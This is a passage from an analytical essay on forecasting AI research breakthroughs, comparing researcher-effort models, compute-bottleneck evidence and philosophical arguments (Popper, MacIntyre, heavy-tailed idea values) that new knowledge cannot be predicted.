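The last column uses a gain of 7, Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer. With a return of 1, a field that has become seven times as efficient needs seven times as much research effort each year to keep improving at the same percentage rate. With a return of 0.4, it needs about 200 times as much, which no industry could supply for long. Even at the highest return in the table, the effort needed more than doubles.

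If effort stopped growing, efficiency would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. How quickly growth slows depends on λ. If λ is 1, the growth rate halves within about eleven months in all three rows, so a field that had been tripling its efficiency every year would then multiply it by about 1.7 a year. If λ is 0.4, as the AI Impacts survey suggests for researchers, halving takes a little over two years. Large companies can therefore stop expanding and see little change at first, especially if the extra researchers were mostly duplicating one another's work.

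These figures have the same weakness as the simple method that gave the wrong answer for Stockfish. AI companies have expanded very quickly in recent years, and efficiency may not have caught up with the larger effort, in which case the true return is higher. Progress could equally be faster than current effort can sustain, as it was for Stockfish, in which case the true return is lower.

The result also depends on which inputs are counted. The number of staff at the leading companies started low and has grown faster than the total number of AI researchers. If many of the ideas come from universities and smaller firms, counting only those staff overstates the growth of research effort and so understates the return on it. It also leaves out the computing power that companies use to run AI systems as research assistants, which was probably a small input until coding agents became common.

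Giving each input a fixed weight is a further simplification. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated from American patent data for 1968–2019 that research equipment and research labour are complements, so adding more of one helps less without more of the other. If this also holds in AI, the slower-growing input matters more over time, and a fixed weight would understate the harm from a shortage of it.

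The ratio's main weakness, which Douglas and Verstyuk's fit shares, is that it cannot show that effort causes progress. The ratio would also be 1 if effort and efficiency both tripled every year for unrelated reasons. To distinguish causation from coincidence, forecasters would need data from companies or periods in which effort grew at clearly different rates.

### Whether ideas are really the problem

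The dispute over Bloom and colleagues' results is partly about what counts as a steady pace. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. That was growth of 1.5% a year when yields were around 100 bushels, but only 1% when they were around 150. Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas had become harder to find, while their critics would say that the same effort kept producing the same improvement. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point in their 2017 paper, where they suggest "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" as a more accurate title.

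In AI the two standards could give opposite answers. If the return to research and λ are both 1, a fixed amount of effort would add the same absolute amount to efficiency every year, so research would have become harder by Bloom and colleagues' standard but not by the critics'. Bloom and colleagues' standard is better for forecasting breakthroughs, because researchers measure the gain from an advance like the transformer as a multiple. A sevenfold gain over today's methods is a much larger absolute improvement than one was in 2017.

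Guzey and Rischel, two of the critics whom Clancy discusses, argue that most progress comes from entirely new technologies. Breeding a faster horse may get harder every year, but people can invent the car. Bloom and colleagues had anticipated this objection and also studied broad outcomes, such as years of life saved. Medicine has moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy and gene therapy, yet saving another year of life takes more and more clinical trials. For AI, the objection is a reason to measure research productivity across changes of architecture. A study of improvements to LSTMs alone would have found steeply falling returns and missed the transformer. The calculation for AI companies partly avoids this mistake because its estimates of efficiency growth include gains from new designs, but it assumes that new designs will keep arriving.

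An article in the magazine Asterisk attributes the apparent fall in research productivity to markets. Bloom and colleagues usually measure ideas by their results, such as crop yields. If plant breeders developed better seeds and farmers did not buy them, yields would stagnate, and it would look as though the breeders had run out of ideas. The article relies mainly on a 2025 paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, which compares American firms' R&D spending with their patents. Patents per dollar of R&D at the average firm have risen by about 50% since 1977. The data are too noisy to confirm an increase, but they show nothing like the fall that Bloom and colleagues' results would predict.

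Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. This is close to the idea of an advance that changes what later research builds on. Firms produced three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar of R&D as in 1977. Yet the stock market value of the average patent had fallen, which suggests that firms were getting smaller rewards for good inventions. *Asterisk* connects this with research by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that American firms had kept improving their own productivity at the old rate, but that the less productive ones had gained market share.

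Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, however. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. Some measures of science that do not depend on markets also suggest a slowdown. Clancy reports that, before the 1970s, nearly 90% of Nobel prizes in the sciences went to discoveries published in the preceding twenty years, compared with about half more recently. This could mean that recent discoveries are less important, or only that the prize committees have a long backlog of older ones. Clancy reviewed many such measures before Fort and colleagues' paper appeared, and found few exceptions to the rule that progress at a constant percentage rate takes growing effort. He left open whether the cause is nature or the way institutions organise research.

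The market explanation applies poorly to AI. A better method raises algorithmic efficiency even if no customer pays for it, so weak competition between firms in the wider economy cannot explain any fall in research productivity measured this way.

Other explanations do apply to AI. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* points out that many combinations of parameters would fit Bloom and colleagues' data equally well. Bloom and colleagues fixed the gains from adding researchers and the economic value of each idea, so β had to account for the whole decline. Duplicated work among a growing number of researchers could explain some of the decline.

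A fall in the average ability of researchers could also explain part of the apparent fall in research productivity. Erdil and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that people who join a field as it expands may be less productive than those already in it. Suppose that semiconductor research grew from 100 people to 1,800, and that each newcomer was a quarter as productive as the original staff. The effective workforce would then have grown about fivefold, not eighteenfold. If chips kept improving at a constant rate, research productivity would also have fallen about fivefold rather than eighteenfold, and the newcomers' lower productivity would account for the remaining factor of about 3.4.

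The cause of low research productivity makes little difference to a forecaster who expects the workforce to keep expanding, because the next doubling produces less progress either way. The cause matters more if hiring slows. When a company's staff grows 2.5-fold in a year, at least 60% of them have been there for less than a year. If productivity is low because so many people are new, it should recover as they gain experience. It would not recover if ideas were running out or the newcomers were less able.

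## The view that computing power sets the pace

On the compute view, a company's chip purchases matter more than its headcount, because researchers already have more ideas than they can test. An idea becomes a breakthrough when hardware is fast and cheap enough for researchers to show that it works, or when computing budgets grow large enough for it to beat older methods.

### Ideas that waited for hardware

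In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of the field's history that general methods able to use ever more computation eventually outperform others by a large margin. He thinks researchers keep missing this because they plan as if the available computing power were fixed. That is nearly true during a single project, so building human knowledge into a program helps at first, but over a slightly longer period computing becomes so much cheaper that a simpler method works better.

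The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games they played against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods that used much more computation beat methods built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

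Sutton applies the argument to breakthroughs and makes a modest forecast of their content, that the winning method should be one that keeps improving as computation grows. But he chose his cases in hindsight, and he gives no rate or dates. He also writes that massive computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use", but cheap computing doesn't explain how somebody found that means.

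Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. She dates backpropagation to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and the 1980s. By 1989 researchers had combined it with convolutional networks, the type to which AlexNet belongs. Most of the necessary algorithms therefore existed decades before researchers widely accepted deep networks as promising.

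Training such a network is mostly a matter of multiplying big tables of numbers. An ordinary processor works through its instructions in sequence and moves data to and from memory along a single channel, so networks with many layers were impractical. Researchers knew this, and essays from the early 1980s called for massively parallel hardware. Several groups built such machines, but most suited the rule-based AI of the time. Specialised chips for neural networks had too few customers to pay for their development.

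Chipmakers developed graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games and film. GPUs are good at doing many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on them. Hooker illustrates the difference GPUs made with a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

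This history supports the compute view on timing, because more researchers in 1990 would have faced the same slow machines. But a forecaster who tracked total computing power would have missed the date. General-purpose computing grew exponentially throughout those decades, and the wait ended when a different kind of chip, paid for by video game players, became available. Hooker admits that nobody can easily tell whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware. She also blames software, since the programming languages that AI researchers favored until the mid-1990s were awkward for building neural networks.

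Her argument applies to future breakthroughs too. Chipmakers now design AI chips around the operations that existing neural networks use most. Capsule networks, an unconventional design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs. If the next breakthrough needs a different kind of hardware, buying more of today's chips may not make it happen sooner.

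### Separating better algorithms from bigger budgets

A numerical test of the compute view has to separate the gains that came from better methods from those that came from more computing. Ho and colleagues did this with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of text used to train it:

error = c₀ + c₁/N^p + c₂/D^q

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The error falls as N and D increase, but by less each time. Ho and colleagues represent better algorithms by letting the "effective" values of N and D grow by a constant percentage each year. A 2020 model then counts as larger than a 2015 model with the same number of parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so they can convert growth in the effective values into a reduction in the compute needed. Their doubling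 time of about eight months means that algorithmic efficiency grew nearly threefold each year.

If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, it was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. The compute developers actually used grew about a million-fold in the same period. Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to attribute 60–95% of the reduction in error to larger models and datasets and 5–40% to algorithms.

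The division of credit between algorithms and compute is uncertain because developers tended to adopt better algorithms and larger budgets at the same time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that correcting for this correlation could reduce the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of about ten. No comparison in Ho and colleagues' data shows a saving close to 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues' result also concerns model performance, and compute could account for most of the improvement without determining how often researchers find a new method.

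Other estimates differ partly because they cover more of the development process. Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining, but developers also improve models afterwards, for example with reinforcement learning. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates growth of 3.5x a year for the whole process, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2x to 37x. Whitfill and colleagues started from the rate at which AI systems have become able to do longer software tasks, then subtracted the part they could attribute to training compute.

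Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of 10x a year, also for the whole process. They also note that the training time needed to match GPT-2's error in predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. The estimates measure different things, and the interval around 3.5x contains all of them, so the spread from 2.5x to 10x is not good evidence that progress has sped up. Estimates for the newest models are especially uncertain because companies have disclosed little about training compute since 2024.

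### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues avoided the problem of correlated historical data by running experiments. In the first set, called ablations, they changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same error. The gains from these changes overlapped. Multiplied together, they implied that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

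In the second set they trained three designs at different sizes to see how each responded to more compute: a modern transformer, an LSTM and a "retro" transformer with four later improvements undone. As compute increased, the two transformers improved at nearly the same rate, so the later improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. The LSTM improved more slowly. The transformer's compute advantage over it was 7.9-fold at a fairly high level of error and 29-fold at a lower one.

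Gundlach and colleagues also calculated the effect of a change in how developers divide their compute between model size and training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers with growing compute budgets to spend most of the increase on larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. The correction made little difference to small models, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it cut the compute needed at 2023 budgets by a factor of 3.7, assuming developers had followed the earlier advice.

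The revised version of their paper puts the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360-fold, or about 2.1x a year. The transformer and the new division of compute account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and everything else they included multiplies it by only 2.6. Their total is about a sixth of Ho and colleagues' figure. They did not test better training data, which might explain some of the difference.

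These results change what a measured rate of algorithmic progress means. The compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so a design whose advantage increases with scale seems to improve every year even if nobody changes it. This effect produces the 63% annual improvement that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for modern models compared with LSTMs. A forecaster who took that figure for the rate of discovery would credit new ideas with gains that came from more compute. If compute budgets stopped growing, this part of algorithmic progress would stop too, no matter how many researchers were working.

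Compute alone does not explain these figures. The transformer's gain depended on someone inventing the transformer, and a larger budget spent on LSTMs would not have produced it. The experiments therefore support the narrower claim that compute determines how much researchers gain from a breakthrough once they have found it. Compute may also affect whether they find it, since a team with few chips could reject a method whose advantage appears only in large experiments.

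A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Researchers spent years learning how best to enlarge transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on enlarging LSTMs.

### Whether researchers can substitute for compute

If researchers need large experiments to recognise good ideas, a shortage of experimental compute should slow discovery directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for the final training of released models and 90% for experiments. A shortage would slow discovery less if extra researchers could make up for it, for example by designing smaller and better-chosen tests.

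Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It measures how readily one input can replace another. A common formula for combining experimental compute K and researchers L into a single quantity of research effort is:

effort = [w·K^r + (1−w)·L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ−1)/σ

The weight w reflects the importance of compute. If σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function that Douglas and Verstyuk used. If σ is above 1, researchers can replace compute without limit. The table shows how research effort would change if a company added researchers but no compute. The company starts with a balanced mix, and compute has a weight of two thirds, as in the earlier illustration of the return to research.

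| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the researchers | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |
| 1 | 1.3x | 2.2x | 4.6x |
| 2.6 | 1.3x | 3.2x | 20x |

Whether σ is 1 or 2.6 matters little unless the number of researchers increases enormously, but whether σ is close to 0 matters a great deal even for ordinary hiring.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If compute and labor are close substitutes, the companies should have used far more compute per employee in response.

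The first version of the analysis gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of σ = 2.58. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with about 2.6% more compute per employee. By this estimate, a shortage of chips need not hold research back for long, because companies could hire more people instead.

The second version accounts for the growing size of AI models. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best existing ones, each experiment needs more compute every year. Compute has become cheaper per unit, but the cost of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. This version's estimate is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

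Whitfill and Wu do not know which version is right, and their data are too weak to settle the question. The staff figures include people who do no research, and some of the salaries come from job advertisements. They also lacked figures for experimental compute at each company, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent nine times as much on research compute as on training that year, although the two sources may define research differently.

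A wrong ratio would not matter if it stayed constant, but a changing one could invalidate both estimates. The assumption is a bigger problem for the second version, because it fixes the number of large experiments each company can run, which is one of the inputs under study. It also puts training compute on both sides of the fitted equation. The second version's R² of 0.98 is therefore much less impressive than it looks.

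The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the point where labour and compute stop being good substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They would prefer an experiment in which companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

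### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker work out what follows if compute really does set the pace. They measure AI progress by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete half the time. Their model rests on these assumptions:

- The time horizon depends on effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency).
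- Algorithmic efficiency follows Jones's equation, with experimental compute in place of researchers.
- Experimental and training compute grow at the same rate.
- The time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025.

When growth is steady, the model reduces to one line:

growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of a larger training budget, and λ/β, the return to research, is the effect of better algorithms discovered through more experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for the return to research, so each percentage point of growth in compute adds roughly 0.9 points to growth in the time horizon. If the growth rate of compute halves, progress also halves, and about half of the lost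 progress is due to slower improvement in algorithms.

They applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, as the press reported them in September 2025. In these projections, compute keeps growing at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. AI systems would then reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At a stricter standard of 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

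As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, as their forecasting model requires. The largest language models fell slightly below the line. If that reflects diminishing returns to compute, the delays would be longer, and a one-week time horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

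This check tests the link between compute and performance, but not the assumption that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge is contestable. In a variant that includes researchers and lets staff numbers keep growing, halving the growth of compute reduces progress by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small mostly because training compute directly affects performance and because OpenAI's compute had grown much faster than the 1.6x a year they assume for its staff, so it is not independent evidence that people matter little.

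The model's dates are already outdated. It starts from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, but in January 2026 METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Unless compute growth accelerated in the same proportion, something else contributed to the change, and a model with compute as its only input cannot be used to identify it.

### Compute that many teams had

Those who think researchers matter most reply that many teams had enough compute to make the major breakthroughs, but very few made them. Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two GPUs made for video games. The Google team trained the original transformer on one machine with eight GPUs, and the largest version took three and a half days. Many university and company laboratories had comparable hardware in the years between those two advances, so a lack of chips cannot explain why they did not invent the transformer.

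In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute developing each one took. Half would still have been possible if no project could use more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or more hardware than the equivalent of eight Nvidia H100 chips. He concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

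Among innovations that needed significant resources, the computing power required doubled every year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3x a year. On these figures, developing a typical innovation of this kind takes a shrinking share of the world's chips. Whether more teams can get enough chips depends on how widely the new ones are distributed.

Barnett counts every innovation equally, but Gundlach and colleagues found that a couple of advances produced nearly all of the gain they could explain. The half of his catalogue that a strict limit on computing power would rule out might therefore matter more than the half it would allow. Large-scale pretraining is the clearest example of an advance that required a big budget. Hooker cites an estimate that training GPT-3 cost more than $12 million, which few academic laboratories could have paid, and a smaller version would have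 been weaker evidence for the value of scale.

Defenders of the compute view can also accept that the transformer took little computing power to invent. They can argue that hardware determines when an advance becomes possible and that, with many capable teams, one of them will soon find it. But how soon depends on how many people are looking, so the number of researchers still matters. This argument also separates the invention of a method from its effect on the field. The transformer was introduced as a better way to translate text, and it became the basis of nearly all language models partly because its advantage grew with computing budgets.

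The compute view therefore fits some of the reference cases better than others. It accounts well for the delay between backpropagation and AlexNet, and even better for pretraining. It explains why the transformer later became important, but not why a particular team found it in 2017.

### How the choice of input changes a forecast

The forecasts differ when experimental compute and research staff grow at different rates. Suppose the return to research is 1, staff numbers grow 2.5x a year, and the growth of experimental compute slows from 3.3x to 1.8x a year. Algorithmic efficiency would keep growing 2.5x a year if only researchers mattered, but its growth would eventually slow to 1.8x a year if only compute mattered. If hiring stopped but experimental compute kept growing 3.3x a year, the researcher-based forecast would show growth in efficiency falling towards zero, while the compute-based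 one would show it staying at 3.3x.

A forecaster who holds this view would therefore expect a shortage of chips, electricity or capital to slow algorithmic progress, even during a hiring boom. The forecaster would judge spending by neolabs (heavily funded research companies that do not yet have a product) mainly by how much computing power it bought. Changes in computing power can also be foreseen earlier than changes in headcount, because data centres take a long time to build and companies announce their plans, although those plans may change.

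Total chip purchases are still too crude a measure. A company can buy many more chips and use nearly all of them to serve customers or train one very large model, leaving its researchers with no more compute for experiments than before.

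## The view that breakthroughs cannot be forecast from inputs

Sceptics reject the assumption, shared by the effort, rising-cost and compute views, that breakthroughs have a fairly stable relation to something a forecaster can count. Some argue on philosophical grounds that nobody can predict a new idea without already having it. Others point out that a few people or ideas may produce most of the value, in which case totals and averages would be little help in predicting the next advance. Sceptics can also cite leading experts who dismissed an advance shortly before somebody made it.

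### Popper and MacIntyre on predicting new knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper set out his version of the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict the course of history from general laws. In outline, he argues:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
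3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Only the second step of Popper's argument matters for forecasting AI research. Popper found it convincing in itself, because we cannot know today what we shall know only tomorrow. An article on Mises Wire argues that if we could predict a piece of future knowledge, we would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge. The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with someone in 1957 who has a clear idea of the internet and how it would work.

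Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar argument in *After Virtue* (1981), using the example of the wheel. Suppose a Stone Age forecaster predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years, and a listener asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a disc that turns around an axle, and in doing so invents the wheel. Ballor, in *Tempering predictions of progress*, quotes MacIntyre's general conclusion that predicting a radically new concept is incoherent, because the forecaster must work out the concept to state the prediction.

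By the same reasoning, anyone who had predicted the transformer in 2015 in enough detail to tell it apart from other possible designs would have invented it.

However, the argument covers only radically new concepts. Ballor discusses a speech in which Bill Gates predicted advances in speech recognition, touch screens and tablets that could read handwriting. These were new combinations of existing concepts, so Gates could describe them without inventing anything, and all three are now ordinary products. Some AI breakthroughs were also of this kind. Researchers had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation by 1989, so a forecaster could have described something like AlexNet decades before 2012. Large-scale pretraining also extended known methods.

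A forecaster can also predict that a problem will be solved without knowing the solution. In 2015, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that someone would find a better way than the LSTM to handle long passages of text, without describing the transformer.

The argument also does not rule out predicting the average rate of breakthroughs. Patent offices forecast how many applications they will receive next year, so that they can hire enough examiners, without knowing what anyone will invent. Ballor accepts that radical innovations are statistically likely even though nobody can know what they will be. MacIntyre also allows a more modest kind of prediction, according to The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*. Popper wrote in his preface that his argument did not refute every social prediction, and that economists could still predict what would happen under given conditions.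 One prediction of that type would be that breakthroughs would become about a third more frequent if the number of researchers doubled.

MacIntyre had earlier made the stronger argument, in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), that scientific explanation requires a type of predictability that the subject matter of the social sciences lacks. Morrison rejected this position in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?* (1972), because she took it to imply that there could never be any social science. On that reading, an equation relating researchers to discoveries would also fail, because it is social science.

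Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of the argument but thought MacIntyre could make it without appealing to unpredictability. In his view, many human events are unpredictable because people's understanding of themselves is part of what makes the events what they are. This fits breakthroughs quite well, because whether an advance changes what later research builds on depends partly on how researchers see their own field, and the advance itself may change how they see it.

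The philosophical argument can also weaken forecasts of the rate indirectly, since one discovery may change how quickly the next ones come. A method that made experiments a hundred times cheaper would alter the relation between research effort and progress, and so the values of λ and β in Jones's equation. Nobody could have allowed for that change without knowing about the method. This is a minor problem for a two-year forecast but a serious one for a thirty-year forecast, because many such discoveries could happen in that time.

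MacIntyre lists three further sources of unpredictability in human affairs: people cannot foresee all their own decisions, they react to one another as players in a game do, and small accidents can have large effects. All three affect AI companies, which, for example, choose research projects partly by guessing what their rivals will do. Drivers are unpredictable in the same ways, but engineers can still forecast the traffic on a road because the differences between drivers mostly cancel out, which happens only when no single person has much effect on the total.

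### When a few ideas produce most of the value

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are common enough to make up a large part of the total. Wealth is heavy-tailed, since the richest person in a city may own more than all the residents of a district combined. The tallest person adds almost nothing to the inhabitants' combined height, so human height is not heavy-tailed.

Suppose that the value of research ideas follows a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed one. The least valuable idea is worth 1 unit, and the chance that an idea is worth more than x units is:

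P(value > x) = x^(−a)

The exponent a determines how heavy the tail is, and a lower exponent makes extreme ideas more likely. If a is 1.2, ideas are worth 6 units on average, but the median idea is worth about 1.8, and 88% of ideas are worth less than the average. The best 1% of ideas produce 46% of the value.

A forecaster who estimates the average from a small sample will usually get it wrong. Ten randomly chosen ideas have only about a 10% chance of including one from the best 1%, so most samples miss the ideas that produce nearly half of the value. Halving the typical error in the average takes a sample 64 times as large with this distribution, compared with four times as large for height.

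The calculation depends heavily on the exponent. If a were 3 instead of 1.2, the best 1% of ideas would produce less than 5% of the value, and averages would be much more informative. Estimating a reliably requires many large advances, which AI does not have. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest a heavy tail, since two changes accounted for most of the gain they could explain. However, the experiments covered only a limited set of well-known innovations.

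If every researcher has the same small chance of finding an outstanding idea, twice as many researchers will find about twice as many outstanding ideas, apart from duplicates. So a heavy tail in the value of ideas does not justify the conclusion, which sceptics sometimes draw, that adding average researchers adds little. Similarly, most lottery tickets are worthless and the average prize is almost no guide to what the next ticket will win, but buying twice as many tickets doubles the chance of winning the jackpot.

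Extra researchers add little only if the heavy tail is in the researchers, meaning that a few of them are far more likely than the rest to make a breakthrough. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 people that produces one breakthrough every four years on average, ten exceptional researchers might each have a 2% chance of making a breakthrough in a given year, while the other 990 each have a 0.005% chance. The exceptional ten would then make about 80% of the breakthroughs.

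| Who joins the field | Breakthroughs per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1,000 ordinary researchers | 0.30 | 3.3 years |
| 10 exceptional researchers | 0.45 | 2.2 years |
| 1,000 with the same mix as before | 0.50 | 2 years |

Doubling the number of researchers in a field raises the rate of breakthroughs by 20% (an elasticity of about 0.26) if the added researchers are all ordinary, but by 100% if they are the same mix as the existing ones. A forecaster who knows only the headcount cannot tell which case applies.

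How much rapid hiring raises the chance of a breakthrough depends on whether the exceptional people would have joined anyway. If AI already attracted the most able researchers when it was small, rapid hiring mostly adds ordinary researchers, each with a tiny chance of making a breakthrough. If talent is hard to recognise beforehand, a larger intake will include more exceptional people by accident. Alex Krizhevsky, for example, was a graduate student when he trained AlexNet. Exceptional ideas are also hard to recognise, and reviewers' scores do not predict how disruptive a paper will become.

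### Problems that more people cannot speed up

Extra researchers may also add little if they cannot easily divide a problem into parts and work on them at the same time. Levin and Maas call the ease of doing this the problem's "surface area". A problem with a small surface area may need a sequence of theoretical breakthroughs, each of which depends on the one before, and hiring more people with doctorates does not remove that dependence.

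They hold that hiring twice as many high-level researchers "does not cleanly scale to twice as many theoretical advances". Computing power and basic hardware can grow with the budget, but they consider human discoveries inherently more uncertain. This is an informed judgment rather than a finding, because they do not measure how advances vary with the number of researchers.

Diminishing returns to research do not by themselves show that breakthroughs cannot be forecast from inputs, because a forecaster can include diminishing returns in an equation. For example, the elasticity of 0.4 implied by the AI Impacts survey already means that twice as many researchers produce much less than twice as much progress.

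Surface area poses a harder problem, because a breakthrough can change it. Extra researchers may have almost no effect before a theoretical advance, but the same increase in staff could greatly speed up progress afterwards, when the field may have dozens of separate problems to solve. An elasticity estimated from one of these periods would give the wrong forecast for the other, and an average of the two estimates would not fit either period.

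Levin and Maas suggest several signs by which outsiders could judge how much extra resources would help:

- Researchers have a clear list of smaller problems whose solutions would together achieve the goal.
- They have several possible ways around each obstacle, so that one failure does not stop the work.
- Experiments give quick results.
- Progress depends more on equipment and computing than on theoretical insight.

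They would also watch how laboratories behave. If leading scientists admit that they would not know how to use a much larger budget, more money is unlikely to help. A laboratory that suddenly seeks far more funding has probably found a way to use it. Funders can misjudge whether more money will help. Levin and Maas think DARPA, the American military research agency, did so when it spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993.

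These signs could help a forecaster predict progress on problems that researchers have already defined, but they are less useful for predicting breakthroughs that define new problems. Levin and Maas themselves consider the possibility that a single discovery, perhaps from mathematics or neuroscience, could suddenly make human-level AI possible with existing technology. Such a discovery might cost almost nothing to put into practice, and large budgets would have done little to produce it.

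They think this would be surprising because comparable projects, such as the atomic bomb, the Moon landings and the Human Genome Project, all required large-scale engineering. But people remember those as great projects because they were large, so the list cannot show how often a cheap discovery makes an expensive project unnecessary.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the surprise of experts

The sceptics' best-known historical example comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who expected to obtain power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech. Soon afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, by his own account while crossing a street.

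Physicists at the time could break up a nucleus by firing particles at it, but nearly all the particles missed, so the experiment used far more energy than it released. Rutherford's estimate was reasonable for that method. Szilard thought of using neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. If a neutron could split a nucleus and release two more neutrons, those could split two more nuclei, then four, and so on. The reaction would continue without more particles from outside.

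The episode shows that a leading expert with access to all the published evidence can be wrong about what is possible, even weeks before someone has the idea that proves him wrong. Counting physicists or adding up their budgets in 1933 would not have revealed that Szilard was about to have this idea.

The story is very weak evidence of how often experts fail in this way, because people retell it for its drama. Estimating the frequency would require a list of all the ideas that leading scientists dismissed, including the many that did fail and that nobody remembers. Experts also sometimes expect breakthroughs too soon. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

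The later history of the chain reaction gives the sceptics less support. Szilard spent years looking for an element that would work. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that neutrons split uranium. By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had independently found that the splitting released extra neutrons, and a team in Chicago achieved a self-sustaining reaction in December 1942. Szilard's idea was unpredictable, but once physicists knew that neutrons could split uranium, the number of able people working on the problem made rapid progress likely.

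Szilard's 1933 idea also shows that a prediction can do more than name a problem without providing the solution. He described the mechanism of a chain reaction more than five years before anyone knew of a material in which it could occur. A forecaster who knew of his work could have predicted that such a material might exist, and that more people searching would find it sooner.

### A rate with wide error

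Forecasters who use research inputs can accept most of the sceptics' examples. They claim that a field with more people, money and computing power should have more breakthroughs on average, with a wide margin of error. They do not claim to know what the next breakthrough will be, who will make it or exactly when. Rutherford was wrong about one possible discovery, which does not count against a forecast of how many discoveries physicists would make in a decade.

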